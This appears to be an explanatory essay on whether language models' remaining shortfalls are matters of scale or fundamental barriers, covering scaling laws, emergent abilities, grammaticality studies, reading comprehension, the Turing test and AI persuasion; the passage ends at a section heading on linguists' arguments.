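# Are the remaining deficits of language models matters of degree, or do they hide fundamental barriers?

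## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until it predicts well what comes next in enormous amounts of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. By early 2026 almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems like these, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts. The experts call the systems' abilities "jagged" because a model can match specialists on graduate-level science questions and then fail at something basic.

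Some people expect those failures to fade as models get more data, computing power and memory. Others suspect that at least a few come from the design itself, in which case a bigger model of the same kind would keep failing in the same places. *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, an essay from the end of 2022 by the pseudonymous writer Philosophy Bear, took one of the strongest versions of the first view. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person.) It claimed that text-only models lacked only one thing, the ability to keep learning after their training had ended.

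### How a language model is made and used

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The programmer Willison (2024) estimates in *Training is not the same as chatting* that a token is about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". An untrained network's predictions are more or less random. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so better predictors have a lower average penalty. The penalty is one bit if that probability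 was one half, and three bits if it was one in eight.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts these weights. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one. A model acquires whatever grammar or geography it has because this improves its predictions, and no programmer enters it by hand.

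This first stage, pre-training, uses datasets of trillions of tokens, as OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms for that company's systems, and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can complete text but is a poor assistant, so developers add a second stage, post-training. Part of this stage is further imitation, using hand-picked examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The rewards may be based on people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of correctness. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress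 since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data.

That makes "it only predicts the next word" a worse description than it was in 2022. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, says the phrase confuses levels of description, since a human brain is also a predictor at some level. Whether or not he is right, the two models in Philosophy Bear's essay were originally products of the first stage alone, so an argument against pure imitators may not apply to their successors.

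Using a model is separate from training it. Willison compares a model to a stateless function that takes in text, returns the next token, and keeps nothing. With every message in a chat, the software sends the whole conversation again. The amount of text a model can take into account at one time is its context window, which serves as short-term memory. When a conversation outgrows the window, the beginning drops out. A new chat starts from nothing. Within the window, a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples or follow new instructions, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights don't change. The "memory" features of commercial chatbots don't change the weights either. The software saves short notes about the user and adds them to the context of later chats. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new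 memories and tattoos clues on himself.

The main technical reason for freezing a model's weights while it is in use is that new training tends to overwrite old. Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting and have known about it for more than 35 years. Another reason is that thousands of servers run identical copies of one model file, so whatever the model learned from one user, including a malicious one, would change it for everyone. Developers also test a model's safety before release, and as the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026, those tests may no longer hold for a model that has gone on learning since. Developers routinely fine-tune existing models between releases without repeating the pre-training, so Transformer overstates the case when it says they must retrain a model on everything it already learned in order to update it.

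### One missing piece

Philosophy Bear asks the reader to imagine the Great Palm, a model with the fluency of GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and the question-answering skill of PaLM-540B (Google, 2022). Its only inputs and outputs are text. Philosophy Bear treats the ability to make "a reasonable go" at almost all text-in, text-out tasks as sufficient for general intelligence, but does not define the term.

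A definition of intelligence that requires sight or hearing would exclude Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, whose intelligence nobody doubts. The Great Palm's inability to see an apple or hear a tune therefore doesn't by itself rule out intelligence. Philosophy Bear concedes that Keller had touch, taste and smell, and could have found her way through a maze that the Great Palm would need someone to describe. But the essay rejects a requirement of at least one working sense as arbitrary. Much sensory information can also be put into text, as music can be put into notation.

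Philosophy Bear then gives evidence that the model would cope with the text, citing MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on which the average person does badly, and Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In one example from *Recent advances in Natural Language Processing* (Philosophy Bear, 2022), city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Changing the verb changes who "they" are. PaLM got about 96% of such items right. After reviewing what the two models could do, Philosophy Bear found only continuous learning "obviously and qualitatively missing", meaning the capacity to keep adding to long-term memory as you go. In Philosophy Bear's view, adding it would make the Great Palm an AGI. Philosophy Bear concedes that this would be very hard, but expects it would probably take less time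 than getting to GPT-3 and PaLM did.

The argument depends on its last step, which is also its weakest because it rests on one person's failure to think of counterexamples. Philosophy Bear knew this. The essay grants that it is "probable" that people could do some tasks that even the improved model could not, but says that insisting on every last one would be special pleading. Philosophy Bear was not certain whether whole categories of written task might also be beyond the model, unnoticed, and asked readers to send in examples.

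### What would count as parity

"A reasonable go" is a generous standard. *Verbal parity*, posted by the same author on 31 December 2022, proposes a stricter one. Under its first definition, a machine has verbal parity when it can respond in writing to any written input as well as a human would. The author then identifies two problems with this definition. People vary hugely in how well they respond, so it is unclear which human sets the standard, and some inputs require information that only one person has, such as what is in Tom Cruise's pocket.

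The second definition, meant to repair the first, requires the machine to do better than 95% of English speakers at any task put in English. The author says this rules out the pocket example and demands for Nobel-standard poetry, but is still "far too vague a thing to measure".

Read literally, a standard of doing better than 95% of English speakers at every task has two problems. A machine that cannot answer a question fails the standard even when millions of people cannot answer it either. No machine can meet the standard at copying out a short sentence, because nearly everyone copies it perfectly. Changing "better than" to "at least as well as" fixes both problems, but the difficulty of meeting the standard still varies by task. Most English speakers can't begin a problem in organic chemistry, so a decent undergraduate meets it easily there. It is harder to meet at following a story or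 noticing that a friend sounds upset in a letter, because most speakers do these things well. No single person reaches the 95% mark at everything. A model could far exceed the standard in subjects that impress people while falling short at tasks they take for granted.

Still, the author had a fair case for forecasting verbal parity rather than AGI. Verbal parity is more concrete, and reaching it would matter in its own right. The author ends the discussion by asking for specific tasks to put on prediction markets, and complains that most standard tests would be unsuitable because they require at most a few thousand tokens of text.

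### What the first readers said

The comments under Philosophy Bear's essay contain most of the objections people have made since. One reader noted that somebody with amnesia probably remains generally intelligent, so continual learning may not be needed for general intelligence. If that is right, the essay was too cautious and the Great Palm already qualified. But the objection works only against a claim about intelligence. A person who can't form new memories may reason well and still be unable to discuss a long novel after finishing it, or to keep up a correspondence for months.

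Another reader thought the biggest missing piece was agency, because a text predictor answers prompts but doesn't decide what to write about next. Someone replied that a model in constant contact with people would be producing output all the time, which is much the same thing. The first side answered that the physical world also responds constantly to what people do, and nobody calls the Earth an intelligence. Developers have since settled part of this dispute by surrounding models with software, known as scaffolding, that supplies tools, stored notes and a loop of planning and acting. The resulting "agents" pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It remains a separate question whether those goals are the model's own, but they don't have to be for the model to answer a written task.

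The most damaging complaint is that the essay never clearly defines continual learning. By the essay's own description, a chatbot that saves notes to a file is adding to long-term memory, so the problem was half solved by 2024, but not if the weights have to change. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, sets a much higher standard in Transformer. He would require the system to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. A workable definition between these is that continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after deployment, without losing what was there before.

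Two readers were also puzzled by the hybrid of GPT-3 and PaLM. Both models learned by predicting the next word, and PaLM was bigger, so they found it hard to see what GPT-3 would add. The argument works just as well with PaLM alone.

### The moving bar

In the essay's title, Philosophy Bear also charges that people overlook progress because they keep raising the bar. He cites the old joke that intelligence is whatever computers can't do at the moment, and then the criteria on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The criteria for a "weakly general" AI included taking a mathematics exam from images of its pages and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. The stronger kind of AI had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to identify the machine), assemble a scale model of a Ferrari and average 90% on a wide range of exam questions. Hardly any human could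 do all of that, and the test Alan Turing proposed required only conversation.

Some of the essay's readers defended the critics. One agreed that much bar-shifting is probably motivated reasoning but thought it deserved more credit. In this reader's account, people began with a vague idea of a machine that can do whatever a human can, and with a dubious assumption that anything able to talk sensibly about everything must understand everything. ChatGPT then talked fluently but was poor at gathering information or working out what someone wanted, so it was sensible to conclude that the assumption was wrong. Another reader said that the bar may never have moved, because nobody had defined it properly.

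Both sides have a point, and it is possible to tell a fair objection from a mere change of standard. Someone who named a test in advance, saw a machine pass it and then demanded another should explain what the first test missed. The objection is fair, whatever its motive, only if they can name a task that people manage and the machine does not.

### Three different questions

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three questions. The first is whether models have human-level language, meaning that they respond in writing to written tasks about as well as people do. The second is whether they are generally intelligent, and the third is whether they can do the work of an employee.

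The second has proved the hardest to settle by evidence, because people can all be right about what a model can do and still disagree about what to call it. In January 2026, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) carried the writer Robin Sloan's declaration that AGI had already arrived. Sloan argued that "general" is the key word and that the models are general. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes people who accept that language models pass the Turing test but deny that they are intelligent, and others who draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, treats the label as a choice of category, worth having only if it helps people see the system clearly.

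Whether language models are useful at work is an empirical question, but it involves much more than language. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reasons for expecting a slower arrival of AGI, and he puts the lack of continual learning first. This matters to employers because new staff become valuable by learning the job. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens of context holds at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied to Patel in his newsletter Interconnects that memory features and plenty of context could provide much of what employers want. Whichever of them is right, that would not settle whether models read and write as well as people. A model might match any colleague in a single exchange but be useless within days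 because it forgets earlier work, and one that falls short of people in some kinds of writing might still transform an industry.

What follows focuses on the first question, which is narrower than the other two and easier to test. It also lets us set the memory problem aside for the sake of argument, because many written tasks fit easily in the context window and require no lasting learning. When a model fails at one of these tasks, poor memory cannot be the reason. Either scaling up the same kind of system will reduce the failure, at a price somebody will pay, or fixing it will require a different kind of system, if it can be fixed at all.

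## How can a barrier of degree be told from a fundamental one?

People use "barrier" for several kinds of deficit, and many arguments about language models go unresolved because the two sides mean different kinds.

### Four kinds of barrier

A barrier of degree is a deficit that keeps shrinking, at a cost somebody will pay, as the same kind of system gets more data, size, memory or computing. One example is GPT-3's failure on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With 175 billion parameters (weights), GPT-3 did no better than chance after seeing one worked example. Its developers thought the design might be at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which reads left to right like GPT-3, beat chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language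 Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a case where scale alone was enough.

A barrier of cost also shrinks with scale, but so slowly that no one will pay to remove it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens of text and about 22,500 times the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, its large model at the time. In 2022, any deficit that only such a model could fix was a barrier of cost.

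With a barrier of method, scaling up the same approach does not help, but a different design or training method could. For example, a language model with fixed weights and no internet access can only guess at last night's football scores, however big it is, but giving it a search tool solves the problem.

A barrier in principle is a limit that no machine of a stated class can pass, whatever its resources. In geometry, for example, there is a proof that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. A language model faces such a limit when it predicts a text that lists the results of fair coin tosses. No predictor given only the earlier tosses can get its average penalty below one bit per toss.

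Barriers of method and barriers in principle both count as fundamental here, but it matters which one someone is claiming. In the case of GPT-3 and Word in Context, either claim would have been wrong.

### How a deficit changes kind

An impossibility proof applies only to a stated class of methods. For example, trisecting an arbitrary angle is impossible with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but it becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it. For language models, the class might be a network that has to answer at once, a network that may write out its reasoning first, or a network with tools such as a calculator.

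Addition shows how much a model's apparent limits depend on what it is allowed to use. In the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, adding four- or five-digit numbers took GPT-3's 175 billion parameters when the model answered directly. A "scratchpad" for intermediate steps started to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, in a model over 4,000 times smaller. The comparison is uneven because researchers had fine-tuned the small model to use the scratchpad, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to fine-tuning alone. A model with a calculator only has to copy the numbers correctly. So "language models can't do long addition" could have been a claim about the computation required, about a difference of degree, or about hardly any limitation at all, depending on which aids the speaker allowed.

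A barrier of cost becomes one of degree when chips get cheaper or somebody finds a more efficient way to train. Hoffmann and colleagues found one with Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computing as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much training text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Whether a cost is a barrier also depends on what customers will pay. Epoch AI, writing about contexts of up to a million tokens, thinks many users might still accept a doubling in price.

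### A scaling law, worked through

Much of the confidence that deficits are matters of degree comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty per token described earlier. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

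Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the part of the loss due to the model's limited size is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the part due to limited text is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding these to the formula's constant, 1.69, gives a total loss of 1.94. The formula uses natural logarithms, so this equals about 2.8 bits per token, roughly the loss of a model that always gave the true next token a one-in-seven chance.

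To halve the data term, a developer has to double D^b, which means multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. That takes nearly 17 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and the loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.86. Halving the term again takes another factor of 12, or about 200 trillion tokens. The text also has to be new, because the formula describes models trained on each piece of text about once. Under this formula more data always lowers the loss, but at some point the improvement is no longer worth the expense, so the barrier is purely one of cost.

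Most of the loss is E, which more text or a larger model cannot reduce. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the "entropy of natural text", meaning how unpredictable writing is even to a perfect predictor. After "Instead of turning left, she turned", several continuations are reasonable. Someone who knew the exact probability of each would still incur some loss, because the writer picks only one. A person predicting the text would incur it too, so a loss of E does not mean a model is below human level.

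Researchers estimate E from the level at which the fitted loss curve flattens out, rather than measuring it directly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, point out that the best achievable loss equals the true unpredictability only if the family of models can represent any function. If transformers could never learn some regularity in language, E would include the resulting loss as well as the true unpredictability. The value of E therefore can't show whether such a barrier exists.

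### How well the law has held up

The constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the colour of each dot, then refitted the formula and got different constants. The original team confirmed that this was partly because its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit even worse. Error margins as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

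| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Term for limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Term for limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Text needed to halve the text term | about 12 times | about 6.7 times |

The two versions give nearly the same result for the existing model. They differ on how much further models could improve and what that improvement would require, which are the central questions in the debate over barriers.

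Recent work shows the same pattern. Li and Maddison fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with 50 times the computing, where it was noticeably less accurate than on the runs it had been fitted to. Their own, more complicated formula held up better, in tests that went up to 1,000 times beyond the fitted range. Marin Community, which released *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* as part of its Delphi suite of open models, made a more convincing test by publishing its forecast in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the suite's largest model and used 300 times less computing than training that model.

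However, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of runs for all the curves that match the data at least as well as the one the standard method picks. For the same target loss, far beyond the data, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted. This is compatible with the Delphi result because the curve is nearly flat in that range, so two forecasts can be close on loss and far apart on compute. A careful forecaster can say roughly what loss the next big run will reach, but it is much harder to tell from the same curve whether a remaining gap is a barrier of degree or one of compute.

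### Why smooth loss need not mean smooth ability

*A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay from 2025, accepts scaling laws but objects that they measure how well a model predicts text, not general intelligence. This is right as a point about measurement, and the dispute over "emergent" abilities shows how indirect the link between the two can be.

Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. If abilities arrive this way, we can't tell from a series of near-zero scores whether the next model will succeed.

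Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer is 0.1%, which will look like zero on a test of a hundred questions. At 80% per token the chance is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%, so steady improvement on tokens looks like a sudden jump in the score. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the curves became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two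 all-or-nothing scores.

That explains a lot, but partial credit can make a model look better than it is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000, which anyone who needed the sum would consider a failure.

There is also evidence that some jumps survive a change of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of various sizes on the same text and tracked their scores as the loss fell. Scores on reading comprehension and common sense rose from the start. Scores on four sets of exam questions and mathematical word problems stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. That figure depends on their text and how they split it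 into tokens, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. For the exam questions, they also tracked the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold. One of their measures, the Brier score, improved earlier, but they argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task.

A real jump in ability may occur when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to, and chance can affect when or whether that happens. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks the copies split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, and scale changed the odds of learning it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention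 Patterns*, looked inside such models, using ten copies at each of five small sizes, and found when in training each learned to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer rose sharply within a short stretch, at a different time in each copy. All the copies at the two largest sizes learned the skill, but a few of the smaller ones never did. At the moment of the jump, some of the model's attention units had started picking out the earlier tokens that mattered. Transplanting those patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability.

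So Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the reported sudden jumps in ability, but they haven't shown that abilities always grow smoothly. Individual models seem to acquire some skills abruptly, at least when the models are small and the tasks are simple. Averaging over many skills and runs can still produce a smooth curve.

An average improvement can also hide declines on particular tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every type of text its developers compared, yet did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews existing data on how task scores relate to loss and finds that a simple linear law fits well only 39% of the time. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), based on 255 models, compares groups of tasks and finds that scale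 closes some gaps but not others. Performance converged across academic subjects, but for regional varieties of English the outcome depended on how many people speak them. A falling loss therefore can't rule out a fundamental barrier, although these results don't prove that one exists. The evidence has to come from the tasks themselves.

### Three tests

Establishing a barrier in principle requires a proof that covers every machine in the class, which no experiment can provide. Experiments can separate the other three kinds, though less cleanly than people on either side tend to assume.

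One test is to plot a model's error rate on a task against scale and see whether it levels off while people still make fewer mistakes. If it stays level over a wide range of sizes, current methods probably can't close the gap. An error rate that keeps falling may still fall too slowly to reach human level in practice. For example, if the model gets 20% of items wrong, people get 5% wrong, and every tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of the remaining errors, matching people would take more than thirteen tenfold increases, which is more computing than anyone will ever buy.

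A plateau can be mistaken for a fundamental barrier, however. Scores on Word in Context appeared to have plateaued until PaLM. A plateau may also come from adding parameters without adding text. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer who kept adding parameters but stuck to 1.4 trillion tokens would see the loss flatten at about 1.85, and might blame the transformer when the cause was a shortage of text. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) also notes that plateaus may come from poor strategies rather than fundamental limits. Mistakes in the answer key will flatten a curve too. It is sensible to scale model size and text together, and to check a graded score as well as the all-or-nothing one. Marin Community checks both kinds of score with Delphi, because its smaller models stay near chance on the all-or-nothing scores while the underlying probabilities steadily improve.

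One test is whether changing only the design or the training removes the deficit while the data, model size and computing stay fixed. If it does, the old method was at least part of the cause. Baherwani and colleagues ran such a comparison on an artificial puzzle where each output depends on a few scattered inputs. A network that mixes information between positions without attention did about ten times better than a transformer at learning which inputs mattered. They acknowledge that this is one synthetic task, but it is the right kind of evidence.

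If a new method succeeds where an old one of equal scale fails, that doesn't show that the old method would never have succeeded. If GPT-3's developers had built their bidirectional model and it had passed Word in Context, many people would have concluded that left-to-right models face a fundamental barrier, and PaLM would have proved them wrong. The case for a barrier of method is therefore strongest when a new design succeeds at a modest size and the old one doesn't improve over a wide range of sizes. Comparisons at equal scale must also account for computation, because a model that writes out its reasoning may have the same number of parameters as one that doesn't but do far more computing per answer. If a new method fails, that is little evidence about methods nobody has tried.

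**Does the model fail self-contained tasks?** These are tasks short enough that poor memory can't explain failure, such as translating ten sentences using a two-page grammar of an invented language. If a model reliably fails even one such task that people do well on, that would refute, for that model, Philosophy Bear's claim that continual learning was the only thing missing. For the comparison to be fair, the model and the people must get the same text, and the question must not depend on anything only one side could know.

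A failure here doesn't show which kind of barrier caused it. It may disappear in the next, bigger model, so the other two tests are still needed. A success is also hard to interpret, because the answers may have been in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to some of Chinchilla's good results for this reason, since it was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and was more likely to have seen the test material. Newly written tasks avoid this problem, but they cover only the kinds of task that somebody has thought to write.

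## How close are language models to human-level language?

Language models are very close to human level in ordinary English, and on some tests they score higher than people. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from researchers using the word "language" for quite different skills in their tests.

### Form and use

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of a language right. For example, an English speaker knows that "blick" could be a word and "bnick" couldn't, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence means using language to do things, such as reasoning, keeping track of a situation, making a request or flattering somebody.

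The distinction comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that handle language don't respond when people do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs, and some people who have lost almost all their language can still play chess. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against treating fluency as proof of thought, or bad reasoning as proof of bad grammar.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Models' grammar became good once they reached about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their functional skills improved less consistently with scale, and developers had started to add external tools and training on human feedback. The researchers concluded that learning to predict the next word lets a model master the form of language, but not necessarily its use.

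The functional half of that verdict is now out of date. By April 2026 Mahowald himself had a more favorable view: Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, write that large models have learned enough to "demonstrate mastery in normal usage". The improvement came from a change in training method as well as from scale. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that models fresh from pre-training make "lousy conversationalists" despite all they have learned, and that the public ignored GPT-3 until OpenAI fine-tuned it into ChatGPT.

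### Do models know what is grammatical?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested whether bigger models close the gap with people in judging grammaticality. They asked Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 whether 40 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, were grammatical, repeating each sentence ten times, and compared the answers with those of 80 people. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%. The model led because it scored 93.5% on the grammatical sentences. Its overall score implies about 67% on the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. ChatGPT-4 also changed its answer between repetitions slightly more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%).

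The three researchers think it "possible but unlikely" that scaling alone will fix this deficit. Their data give little reason to call it unlikely. ChatGPT-4, the largest of the three models, was the only one to beat chance on ungrammatical sentences, so the deficit was shrinking. But the models differed in training as well as size, and three models from 2023 are too few to establish a trend.

The answer key is also a problem, because it marks as ungrammatical a sentence in which a foreman "saved themselves", which many English speakers would accept. In an earlier study by the same three researchers, people pressed one of two keys, whereas models wrote free answers that the researchers scored. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reanalysed that study in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* and found that people split into two camps on this construction.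 When they gave the models exactly the prompt that people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the people, though two older models stayed near chance.

They also tested the models without asking them questions. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical point being tested, then checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. Models scored at or near 100% on everything except sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, on which people scored only 47%.

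Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, attack this method. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways:

- "cold beer", which is less common but fine
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is odd but drinkable
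- "cold laptops", which makes no sense

In all eight open models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, nonsensical endings lowered the probability more than ungrammatical ones like "water cold" did. Endings that were merely odd lowered it about as much as the ungrammatical ones, and in one model they lowered it more. If probability tracked grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have caused the biggest drop.

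This is what a model that knew grammar perfectly well should do, according to Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. In their account, a writer first chooses a message and then either expresses it correctly or makes a slip. Let e be the chance of a slip and K the number of different slips available. Then, approximately:

P(correct sentence) = P(message) × (1 − e)

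P(twin with one error) = P(message) × (1 − e) × e/K

Dividing the second line by the first leaves e/K, because the message term cancels out. If writers make an error once in a hundred sentences and have ten ways to make it, the ungrammatical version is a thousand times less likely than the correct one, whatever the sentence is about. The message terms don't cancel when two sentences have different messages. People write about drinking laptops far less than one time in a thousand, so a grammatical sentence about that can be less likely than an ungrammatical sentence about something common. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues therefore predicted that the probabilities of unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap, and they confirmed their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

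Leivada, Montero and colleagues are right that nobody can tell from a probability alone whether a sentence is grammatical, but this doesn't show that the models don't distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They concede that all eight models gave well-formed sentences higher probabilities than any kind of deviant sentence, and they call for a different method of testing.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a probe to test whether models represent grammaticality. They recorded the numbers in a network's final layer after it had processed a sentence, averaged them separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and took the direction from one average to the other. A new sentence's position along that direction indicates whether it is grammatical. This worked in a wide range of the 25 open models they studied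 and carried over to many other kinds of error and partly to other languages. Plausibility and the other properties they checked did not fully account for the result. A probe like this can't show that a model uses the information when it generates text, but the result makes it hard to maintain that models represent only how likely a sentence is.

### Reading comprehension, and what counts as a fair test

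The clearest case of a deficit that disappeared is language models' poor performance on a set of 40 comprehension questions. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) tested seven models and 400 people on them. In a typical item, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. People got about 90% right, and the models did worse.

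Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people were looking back at the sentence while answering. They gave the same items to 120 new participants and let only half of them reread. Participants who could reread scored 85% and those who couldn't scored 73%, compared with 81% for GPT-4. Leivada, Montero and colleagues object that preventing rereading handicaps only people, since a model always has the whole text in its context window.

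The objection is fair if the question is whether models match people at written tasks, because people can normally reread. By that standard, GPT-4 fell short. But a newer OpenAI model from the o1 series, which reasons before it answers, got every item right, so it beat people whether or not they could reread.

Two fifths of the same items concern actions that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging. A reader told that Alice and Cleo were kissed by Mary may well suppose that somebody kissed Mary back, but only "no" is scored as correct. People gave more "wrong" answers on these items, and so did the weakest models. Goldberg and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sensitivity to implied meaning that people and models share. The items cover only one narrow kind of implication, but a test that marks such inferences wrong is a poor measure of understanding.

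### Conversation and persuasion

The Turing test measures language use, since the machine has to hold a conversation. In the versions that Jones and Bergen (2024) review in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a judge chatted with one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. Their later experiment, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), was closer to Turing's own proposal. The judge talked to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes and had to pick the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of human character, and GPT-4o, without such instructions, 21% of the time.

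A score of 73% means that judges chose the machine over the real person almost three times out of four. But matching human language takes much more than passing this test, in which a model only has to seem like a plausible stranger for five minutes. That is too short to reveal whether the model would contradict itself after several hours.

Persuasion is harder to dismiss as mimicry. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts. The experts included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament that the researchers organised for the study. They could choose their issues, research them beforehand, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

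Most of the AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from producing more information faster. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it. That qualifies the claim of superhuman persuasion, but tying with coached experts is still well beyond what 95% of English speakers could manage. Persuasion is also the kind of ability that Mahowald and colleagues classed as functional.

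### The argument among linguists

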